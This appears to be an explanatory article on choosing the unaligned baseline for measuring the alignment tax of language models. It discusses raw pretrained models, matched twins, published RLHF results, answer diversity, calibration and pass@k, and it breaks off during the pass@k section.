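# Choosing the Unaligned Baseline for Measuring an Alignment Tax

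## What does an alignment tax compare, and why does it need a baseline?

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system aligned, meaning that the system does what people intend and avoids causing harm. The developer may have to accept worse performance, spend more money or release the system later. Researchers worry about the size of the tax partly because a developer facing a large one may lose customers to a rival who skipped the alignment work.

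An alignment tax is the difference between an aligned AI system and a baseline, a second system that researchers measure or imagine. The aligned system alone is like a payslip that lists net pay but not gross pay, so we can't calculate the tax from it. Researchers have used several baselines, and the size of the tax depends on which one they choose.

Most measurements of an alignment tax concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build these models in stages, and the version from almost any earlier stage could serve as the baseline.

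### How a language model becomes an aligned product

A developer starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Training improves the predictions by adjusting the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The result is a raw pretrained model, or base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) demonstrates this with a small base model that treats an instruction as a passage to complete. Given a request for a packing list, a base model might produce a second request or the rest of a travel blog. Some developers add a last phase of pretraining, usually called mid-training, on a smaller and better collection, often mathematics or code (*Position*, 2025).

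The next step is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses so that it learns to produce such responses. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers requests. For commercial models, the training pairs usually include some examples meant to make the model safer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this last step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The penalty protects the model's existing strengths, because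 training for reward without it can badly damage ordinary language ability. A newer method, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

Harmlessness training uses much the same methods for a different purpose. If people compare answers only on usefulness, RLHF produces a helpful-only model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. If the developer adds examples of refusal, or has people prefer the safer answer, the model learns to refuse some requests. A model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless is called an HHH model. Developers often mix the helpfulness and harmlessness data in one run, so no helpful-only model exists unless someone deliberately trains one.

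The last layer, deployment safeguards, sits outside the model and does not change its weights. It consists of classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and routing rules, which decide what happens to flagged requests. Under one such rule, called fallback, a less capable model answers in place of the main one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, recommends stacking several safeguards because users can still get around any single one, for example by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

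*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that, in practice, developers rarely run the RLHF pipeline only once; they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Some researchers have also moved safety training much earlier. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the model learns safety together with general reasoning before any instruction tuning, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment text to the pretraining mix. A raw model made that way already contains some alignment, so a developer may have no saved version that counts as "the model before alignment".

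### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase, and it first concerned development time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it requires extra code and testing and rules out doing everything the fastest way. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.) He compared two imagined projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one responsible and the other cutting every possible corner.

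Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a talk that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He was referring to a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. Wiktionary's quotations show that by 2021 and 2022 the term had reached papers on language models, where it came to mean something researchers could measure with test scores.

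Later writers tend to quote a short definition from the wiki on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* (2022) defines the tax as what a developer spends to ensure alignment beyond what it would spend on "an unaligned alternative". The text was first copied from the *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and a LessWrong editor then changed the original "unaligned AI" to the current wording. Neither version specifies the alternative, which could be the same model a month earlier, a rival's model, or a system designed differently from the start. Yudkowsky's earlier baseline, the corner-cutting project he described in 2017, was better specified than either.

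The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With No Tax, aligning the system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With Max Tax, alignment destroys all the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The entry treats No Tax as the best possible case, but *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that an aligned system might perform better than the alternative. Whether this ever happens depends partly on the facts and partly on which alternative is used for the comparison.

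### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release.

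To calculate the development tax from a company's accounts, someone must first decide which spending was for alignment. Leike counts the cost of building the RLHF code and hiring the raters. But RLHF also makes a chatbot pleasant to use, so a company with no interest in safety would have paid for much of it.

He defines the performance tax more exactly. There is a tax on a capability X if the unaligned pretrained model has performance Z on X and the more aligned model has a lower performance Z′. Because the definition applies to one capability at a time, the same pair of models can show a tax on translation and none on programming.

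Leike's essay uses three baselines, all reasonable, that would produce three different numbers for the tax. His formula uses the pretrained model. For DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with conservative restrictions, he counts what the product could have done without those restrictions, but didn't do, as a tax, so the baseline is the same model with its safeguards off. He also compares DALL·E 2 with Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two competing image generators that had fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, though he warns that they differed in other ways too.

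Benchmark points are hard to weigh against a budget, so Leike also expresses the tax in terms of computing power. A developer can often improve a model's results by using more compute at inference, when the model answers. One simple way is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the best. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%.

In Leike's first example, a model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice as much compute as before, so the tax is 100%. In his second, a model needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, and Leike multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%. A reader commenting on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post that excerpts the essay, pointed out the error. The other 90% of tasks still need one answer each, so the total is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the old compute, and the tax is 30%. Leike's 40% includes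 all the compute used on the hard tasks, even the one attempt each would have needed anyway. By that method, the tax in his best-of-2 example would be 200%.

Under the corrected rule, if a share p of tasks needs n attempts and the rest need one, the tax is p × (n − 1). This assumes that every attempt uses the same amount of compute, that picking the best answer uses none, and that the developer knows beforehand which tasks need the extra attempts. It also assumes that more attempts help. If a model refuses a legitimate question every time, no finite amount of compute will get it back to Z.

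*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) offers a related conversion, into the training compute that the lost capability is worth. Either way, the unit is easier to price, but changing it does not settle which system should supply Z.

### What an ideal baseline would be

Calling a five-point drop an alignment tax implies that alignment caused it, and that the same system would have scored five points higher without alignment. The ideal baseline is therefore a system that differs from the aligned one only in its alignment.

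Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, needed an unaligned baseline to examine whether safety training worsens a model's answers more for speakers of some languages than for others. Suppose a chatbot gives poor answers in Thai. Safety training may have made it overcautious in Thai, or it may never have been good at Thai. Scores from the finished model alone cannot distinguish these explanations. When the model is compared with an unaligned counterpart, any weakness that existed before safety training affects both models' scores and cancels out.

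For one of their tests they built such a pair from Qwen3-8B-Base, a raw pretrained model from Alibaba. They trained both copies on the same 60,000 multilingual instruction examples, then trained one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 more examples unrelated to safety. The second copy is a matched twin, a model trained identically except for one alignment measure.

The filler examples give the twin as much training as the safety-trained copy. If the twin had stopped at 60,000 examples, the safety-trained copy would have had a third more training, and that might have caused any difference between them. But with filler, the measured tax also includes the loss of whatever the safety-trained copy would have learned from those examples, which is slightly different from the damage done by the safety data itself. The measured tax therefore depends on the choice of filler, even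 when the twin is carefully made.

Almost no full-sized commercial model has a twin trained without safety alignment. Yoon and colleagues call training models from scratch with and without safety alignment prohibitively expensive, and outsiders could not do it properly even with the money, because the companies keep their safety data private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Yoon and colleagues also say that their own pair of small models does not measure the alignment tax of any released model.

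Deciding what the twin should lack is harder than paying for it. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, uses "intent alignment" for a system that is actually trying to do what people want. By that definition, instruction tuning is a form of alignment, so the twin should go without it. Yoon and colleagues use "safety alignment" more narrowly, for training after the pretraining stage that aims to reduce harmful outputs, and their twin keeps its instruction tuning. Most tests consist of requests, and a system that is not trying to fulfil requests will do badly on them however much it knows. Under the broader definition, much of what such tests record as "capability" is therefore alignment.

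The tax also depends on how much alignment is done, so a developer can bring it close to zero by hardly aligning the model at all. Canale guards against this by measuring the loss at a fixed safety target and requiring a stated starting point, such as the pretrained model.

### The sign of the tax and the candidate baselines

On a test where higher scores are better, the alignment tax is the baseline's score minus the aligned system's score on the same task. Write A for the aligned system, B for the baseline and S for the score:

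$$\text{tax} = S(B) - S(A)$$

An alignment tax is positive when the aligned system does worse than the baseline and negative when it does better. Some papers call a negative tax an alignment bonus.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this subtraction with the pretrained model as B. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) makes almost the same calculation for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, but its B is the reasoning model just before safety alignment. It also records no tax whenever the aligned model does as well or better, so its figures don't distinguish a gain from a tie. Yoon and colleagues report how often a judge prefers the unaligned model's answer, so their break-even point is 50%, leaving ties aside. Figures from the three papers are therefore not directly comparable. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that "alignment tax"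 covers a family of trade-offs in the wider literature, and that different studies measure different ones.

The matched twin, M, helps to show what goes wrong with any other baseline. Adding and subtracting its score gives

$$S(B) - S(A) = [S(M) - S(A)] + [S(B) - S(M)]$$

The first bracket is the loss that alignment caused. The second is the score difference between the chosen baseline and the twin, which comes from factors other than alignment and can be positive or negative. Suppose the aligned model scores 70, its twin would have scored 73, and the baseline is a raw model that scores 60 because it often fails to answer the question. Alignment lowered the score by 3 points, but the measured tax is −10 because the baseline's lack of instruction tuning contributes −13. A baseline with an unrelated advantage, such as more training data, would raise the measured tax instead.

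Without M nobody can compute the two brackets separately, and in practice people choose among six substitutes:

- The raw pretrained model, which takes in everything the developer did after pretraining, useful or protective.
- An earlier training checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through, which narrows the comparison to the later stages.
- A helpful-only model, which follows instructions as the finished one does but has had no training to refuse.
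- The same model without its deployment safeguards, which shares every weight with the product and so leaves only the classifiers and routing rules to measure.
- A pure-capability system, the hypothetical product that the developer would have built with the same resources and no concern for alignment.
- A competitor's product, which is what a customer could buy instead, whatever alignment work its own maker put into it.

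## Why does comparison with a raw pretrained model often give a negative tax?

The raw pretrained model is the default baseline largely because it is convenient. A developer has to make one before making a chatbot, so it already exists and takes little work to test. It comes before the stages that most researchers call alignment training. Unlike a competitor's product, it also has the same architecture and pretraining text as the aligned model, which starts from its weights.

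*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines the tax against this baseline and treats much of a positive tax as a kind of forgetting. Safety training changes the weights in many small steps, and part of a step can damage something the model learned earlier. The paper's remedy, gradient projection, uses a few hundred general examples to estimate which directions of change would do this damage, then removes the part of every safety step that lies along those directions.

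When researchers compared large aligned models with the raw models they came from, the aligned ones often did better. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because it would make the tax positive, or zero at best.

### What the early studies measured

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested one of the easiest ways to align a model, a prompt. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models with and without this text in front of each question. The weights were identical, so the comparison came close to isolating the prompt's effect, although the prompted version also presented each question as part of a conversation.

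Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. For two tests of Python programming, HumanEval and QuixBugs, they used versions they had fine-tuned on code. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, which is a positive tax, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

Askell and colleagues also tried context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a prompt that the original model makes with one. On Lambada, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, both the prompt and the distillation produced a small positive tax that varied little with model size.

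In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) created InstructGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers written by contractors and then applying RLHF. The resulting model scored below GPT-3 on several public tests, and they called this drop an alignment tax. To reduce it, they repeated the RLHF while also training the model on samples of GPT-3's original pretraining text.

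The table below shows the tax for their largest model (175 billion parameters), calculated from their published scores. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description. In SQuADv2, QuAC and DROP, it answers questions about a passage and earns points for words that match the correct answer. The translation score also measures overlap, but with a human translation.

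| Test | Prompt | GPT-3's score | Tax after RLHF | Tax after RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 3.8 | −2.6 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.8 | 17.8 | −0.2 |
| QuAC | zero-shot | 42.6 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| QuAC | few-shot | 45.4 | 9.4 | −1.6 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 14.5 | 12.3 |
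| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 13.4 | 3.2 |

The pretraining text lowered the tax in every row and turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain, but on zero-shot DROP it recovered only about 2 of the 14.5 lost points. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of strengthening the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which they tested on their smallest model. Even at 100 times its default strength, the penalty did not recover the losses.

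Human judges preferred InstructGPT, although most of these tests favored GPT-3. Contractors comparing answers to prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Most of the customers had been using an earlier InstructGPT, so their prompts may have suited it. But the results did not change significantly when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts sent to GPT-3.

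In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train models to be helpful and harmless. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF lowered the scores of their small models, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests and stayed level on few-shot ones. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises capabilities was "an almost-categorical no" for large models.

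They warned that people who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones. They also noted that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. The size at which the tax changed sign probably doesn't apply to current models, because developers now train small models on far more text.

GPT-4's average exam score was almost the same before and after RLHF. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores of 73.7% for the raw model and 74.0% for the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, a tax of −0.3 points. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The score fell from 90.9% to 84.1% on the writing part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper. Some of this may be chance, since ten points on a 40-question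 paper is only four questions. The average is good evidence against a large general loss, but a developer who cared about one subject could not rely on it.

### How elicitation sets the sign

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do. It matters especially for a raw model, which only continues text. If a prompt gives several questions with answers and then a new question, the likely continuation is another answer, so a few-shot prompt can reveal an ability that a zero-shot test misses.

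Ouyang and colleagues saw this in their preference tests. When they gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, the contractors' preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. The prompt removed a good part of InstructGPT's apparent advantage without changing GPT-3's weights.

In one of Bai and colleagues' experiments, better prompting of the original model was enough to change the tax from negative to slightly positive. Their largest code model scored higher on HumanEval after RLHF than before it, even when they chose the best sampling settings for each version. But when they put a couple of code examples in front of the original model's questions, it did slightly better than the RLHF model.

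Examples can help InstructGPT more than the raw model. On SQuADv2, they raised GPT-3's score by 5.5 points and InstructGPT's by 10.1, which is why the tax in the table changes from 4.5 to −0.2. InstructGPT probably gained more because it had learned to answer in a conversational style, and the examples showed it the short answers that score well on the test. If so, part of the zero-shot tax came from answer style rather than worse reading.

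Someone could also argue that a raw model should be given examples, because nobody would use it without them, while an aligned model should work without them. On SQuADv2, that comparison gives a tax of 9.9 points. Giving examples only to the aligned model, with the same two models and the same questions, gives a tax of −5.6 points.

The result also depends on how the tester collects answers. On a multiple-choice question, a program can compute the probability the model assigns to each option and take the most probable one as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can score well even if it can't respond properly to a request. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares the pretrained and RLHF versions only on multiple-choice questions because, it says, the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions probably gives it an advantage when answers must be written.

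InstructGPT's zero-shot results mostly showed a positive tax. With pretraining text mixed into its training, it beat GPT-3 on all three ordinary multiple-choice tests. It lost on reading, pronoun and translation tests where it had to write the answer, although it won on summarisation. The prompt format may explain the losses. The prompts were laid out like worksheets, with the word "Answer" before a gap, and Ouyang and colleagues cut off each answer at the first line break. A raw model is good at filling such gaps, and the cut-off hides its tendency to keep writing.

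A chat format can handicap a raw model. Askell and colleagues left completely unprompted models out of their human comparisons because such models would rarely have followed the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a turn. The aligned model can be at a disadvantage without a chat format. Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the raw models to continue "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. RLHF had narrowed the range of text the models were likely to produce, so a test that scores only fixed continuations may measure mostly noise.

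Askell and colleagues found that formatting changes affected Lambada scores much more than their alignment prompt did. A small tax measured in only one format is therefore weak evidence of a real loss.

Giving each model the prompt and format that suit it best is a sensible way to compare what the models can do. Zero-shot requests are a more realistic test of what an ordinary user will get, and they will usually favour the aligned model. A study needs to report both kinds of result to answer both questions.

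### Is the negative tax real?

Even with good elicitation of both models, people can disagree about what a negative tax means because they disagree about whether learning to follow instructions counts as alignment.

A raw pretrained model can score lower than its aligned version when it has the ability a task needs but uses it for something else, as GPT-3 often did. Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3 a short Python program and asked about the purpose of one of its lists. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, although it could answer the question about half the time. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it suggested other stories that someone might write. Ouyang and colleagues call GPT-3's training objective misaligned, since predicting web text is different from following instructions helpfully and safely.

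On this view, misalignment lowers the raw model's score, and the improvement is a benefit of alignment. Leike agrees in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He calls the tax on usability "quite significantly negative" for most uses, because pretrained models "aren't trying to help you". He also thinks most of OpenAI's customers would probably still prefer InstructGPT even if the company used much more inference compute on the raw model.

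On tasks that required using only the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The final stage of InstructGPT's training used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, so a developer choosing between these two models got this improvement for little extra compute.

But hardly any developer faces that choice, since even a company with no interest in safety would teach its chatbot to follow instructions. If the tax is only what a developer loses by insisting on alignment, as Christiano put it, then gains from training that the developer would have done anyway should not offset it.

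Comparison with a raw model also measures the combined effect of greater usability and greater restraint, such as refusing dangerous requests, so a large gain from usability can hide a loss from restraint.

Most of the early evidence can't rule this out because it involved little restraint. Bai and colleagues point out that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. Ouyang and colleagues say they prioritised helpfulness in the training data, and when explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. Askell and colleagues' prompt contained no example of an assistant refusing a harmful request.

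Bai and colleagues trained their models to be harmless, so their results are better evidence that a restrained model can beat a raw one. But their seven tests contained few questions that an overcautious model would refuse. Leike has a similar reservation about the InstructGPT preference results, which leave out content restrictions and other safety measures. He says a product's refusals of legitimate requests may be an additional performance tax.

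*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) shows more clearly where such gains come from. Liu and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers labelled as better and worse, then asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The judges preferred the trained model's summaries 57.5% of the time and the raw model's 19.9%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was 50 points for coherence but only 24 for accuracy. These are real improvements, but summarising a Reddit post seldom calls for a refusal, so they provide almost no evidence about how much restraint reduces performance.

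The experiments in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* come closer to measuring that loss. Although the paper's definition of the tax suggests a different baseline, the experiments start from instruction-tuned models, which already have most of the gain in usability. In one experiment, fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3 to 57.3. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.5 to 72.0, while its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, did not change.

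Gradient projection reduced the drop in IFEval score from 7.0 points to 1.3, so the size of the drop depended heavily on the training method. The experiment used a small model and added safety data in a single stage, after the model's other training was finished. Companies usually mix safety training with other training, and their models' scores could drop by quite different amounts. Still, the result shows that a positive tax can appear when the baseline already follows instructions.

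Both sides can accept all of these numbers. *Position*, in its discussion of competing ideas of AI alignment, recommends that researchers distinguish the broad ideal from the narrower "alignment proxies" they use in experiments. That would help here, because "training with human feedback" and "training to refuse harmful requests" are different proxies that affect performance differently. Someone deciding whether to release a raw model or an instruction-following one can rely on the negative tax. But the same number is misleading for someone worried that a rival will gain by skipping safety training, because the rival will still train its model to follow instructions.

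### How raw is a raw model now?

The word "raw" describes the baselines in the early studies a little loosely. Bai and colleagues' "base code models" had extra training on Python programs before RLHF began. They were a sensible baseline for a programming test, but they were not fresh from pretraining on general text.

The problem is harder with newer models, because a recent raw model may have learned a good deal about answering requests before instruction tuning starts. The web has always contained questions with answers, and since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 it has also contained many chatbot conversations. Developers can also add instruction-like text themselves, for example during mid-training.

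Moving instruction data into pretraining changes the measured tax without changing the aligned model. Suppose an aligned model scores 75 and a raw model trained on ordinary text scores 60, so the tax is −15. With some instruction data in pretraining, the raw model might score 73, and the tax becomes −2. The developer has only taught the same skill earlier, but it would look as though most of the alignment bonus had disappeared.

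The raw model may also have learned to refuse some requests during pretraining, perhaps from chatbot conversations. Both models will then lose points on those requests, and the subtraction will cancel the loss, making the tax look too small. To know which effect is larger, researchers would need to know what was in the pretraining data, and companies rarely publish that in enough detail.

Outsiders usually can't test the raw versions of the most capable commercial models. OpenAI published exam scores for GPT-4's raw model but did not release the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't release the raw versions of their current flagship models. Outsiders can read the scores a company chooses to publish, but they can't try a better prompt or a different format, and either could change the sign of a small tax.

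Researchers can instead use models whose developers release the raw weights, such as the Qwen3-8B-Base model that Yoon and colleagues used for their matched twins. They can then repeat a test with several kinds of prompt and check whether the tax keeps the same sign. The tests don't show how much instruction-like text was in the pretraining data. Bai and colleagues' results are also a reason to be careful about applying a small model's tax to a much larger one.

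## What does the raw model do better, and is that loss a tax?

The negative taxes in the early studies mostly came from tests that score one answer to each question. When researchers collect many answers to the same question, or compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, the raw pretrained model often does better than the aligned one, which makes the tax positive against the same baseline.

### Diversity of answers

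A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Alignment training often makes the answers more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) calls this effect "response homogenization".

Liu, an independent researcher, collected ten answers from an aligned model to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A program broke each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters and put two answers in the same cluster if at least 40% of the pairs found in either one appeared in both. On 40.0% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster.

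This is a problem for estimating a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking how much they disagree. With only one cluster, the disagreement is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Liu scored uncertainty measures by how often they are higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, so chance is 0.5. On the single-cluster questions, disagreement scored exactly 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, scored 0.603. This score is still weak, but token entropy needs only one answer.

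Liu then compared the raw and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 200 of the questions. The raw model's answers formed a single cluster on 1.0% of these questions, and the tuned model's on 28.5%. If a question counts as a success when the answers form at least two clusters, the scores are 99.0 and 71.5, and the tax is 27.5 points. Liu instead defines the tax as 1 minus the ratio of clusters to answers, which uses no baseline. By that formula even the raw model has a tax of about 0.07, because its ten answers formed 9.26 clusters on average.

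The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens (words or parts of words), and short answers have less room to differ. In a check on 50 questions, the single-cluster rate fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 8% at 200. Other instruction-tuned models had much lower rates even with short answers: 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, the same as raw Qwen. Liu also reports that the single-cluster rate rose from 28% to 55% as the similarity required for clustering went from 0.3 to 0.5, which is hard to accept because a stricter threshold can only split clusters.

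*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) provides better evidence that alignment hurts performance on some tasks. It compares raw Llama-3.1 models with four aligned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models chose 7 far too often. The raw models also chose 7 most often, but their choices were much closer to even.

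When asked for ten numbers at once, three of the four aligned 70-billion-parameter models spread their choices more evenly than the raw model did, partly by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. The raw model repeated numbers about as often as a real random process would.

A program can supply random numbers, so West and Potts also tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and played whatever beat its most likely move. In hide and seek, the opponent searched the most likely hiding place. A model's score is the percentage of rounds it won minus the percentage it lost, and the table gives the tax calculated from these scores for the 70-billion-parameter models. The raw model scored −15.0 in rock paper scissors and 51.0 in hide and seek.

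| Aligned version | Tax, rock paper scissors | Tax, hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | 6.3 | 44.8 |
| Tulu, direct preference optimization (DPO) | 19.0 | 81.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe with reinforcement learning | 18.6 | 84.6 |
| Meta's Llama-Instruct | 35.1 | 89.0 |

These losses are large, but few users need a chatbot to beat an opponent who can read its probabilities. West and Potts add that the loss may even help safety, since unpredictable strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

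Their poetry contest is closer to ordinary use, but it was small. For each of four topics, people compared four-line poems, five from each of three models. The raw model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics and never won for pleasantness. When the judges chose the poem they preferred, the raw model won on one topic, although its poems usually ranked low. Whether this result shows a tax depends on whether the user wants an original poem or a pleasant one.

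More varied answers are not always more useful. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the raw and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on open-ended questions and confirmed that the chat model's answers were more alike. To find out what was missing, they took five raw answers for each chat answer and asked GPT-4 how helpful each raw answer was and whether the chat answer already covered it. Raw answers with content missing from the chat answer were usually unhelpful, including one that was a block of computer data.

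The chat model also wrote much longer answers, and a single answer often contained points that the raw model spread over several. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the raw model usually took one side while the chat model usually presented both, so someone who reads only one answer gets more variety from the chat model.

This suggests another reason for caution about the 40% figure, since Liu's 40-token limit leaves little room for an answer that covers several views. But Lake and colleagues measured information, as judged by another aligned model, and their result doesn't explain away the losses in games or original poetry.

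### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is better calibrated than one that is always certain and right 80% of the time, even though it is less accurate. Researchers usually report calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better, so the tax here is the aligned model's calibration error minus the baseline's.

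The best-known example is GPT-4. OpenAI found that the raw model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training made its calibration worse but hardly changed its average exam score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this result as part of a wider pattern in which instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

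Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested many newer models on questions that require a written answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct. Across more than 650 experiments, raw models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident.

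Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts with the penalty used in pretraining, which is high when a model gives low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose that on some questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would lower the penalty, and pretraining usually makes improvements that simple. The model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains, but the rest of the explanation is a conjecture that their experiments support.

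Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, so it doesn't necessarily harm calibration. RLHF and DPO use different penalties. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the raw and supervised versions were better calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

The reward used in RLHF can make overconfidence worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier findings that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. It also reports that instruction-tuned models are better calibrated when they state their confidence in words than when researchers read it from their probabilities. A calibration tax measured only from probabilities may therefore overstate the loss to users.

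*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat model more than those of the raw model, which was already well calibrated on individual wordings.

Calibration is also fairly easy to repair. Liu fitted a simple curve that converts an aligned model's token entropy into a probability of error, which reduced calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021. The method needs a set of questions with known answers, but no retraining. Reinforcement learning can itself improve calibration if the reward is suitable. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own confidence in its answers as the reward, and calibration improved on mathematics and multiple-choice tests without a loss of accuracy.

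### Repeated attempts

Programmers sometimes ask a model for many solutions and run them all to see whether any works. The matching measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In a made-up test of 100 problems, a raw model solves each of the first 60 with probability 0.4 per attempt, each of the next 20 with probability 0.03, and none of the last 20. Further training raises the probability to 0.8 for the first 60 but lowers it to zero for the next 20.

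| Attempts (k) | Raw model | Trained model | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 48.0% | −23.4 |
| 10 | 64.9% | 60.0% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 79.0% | 60.0% | 19.0 |

The trained model is almost twice as good as the raw model on the first attempt. But by the hundredth attempt, the raw model has solved nearly all of the 20 problems that the trained model can no longer solve.

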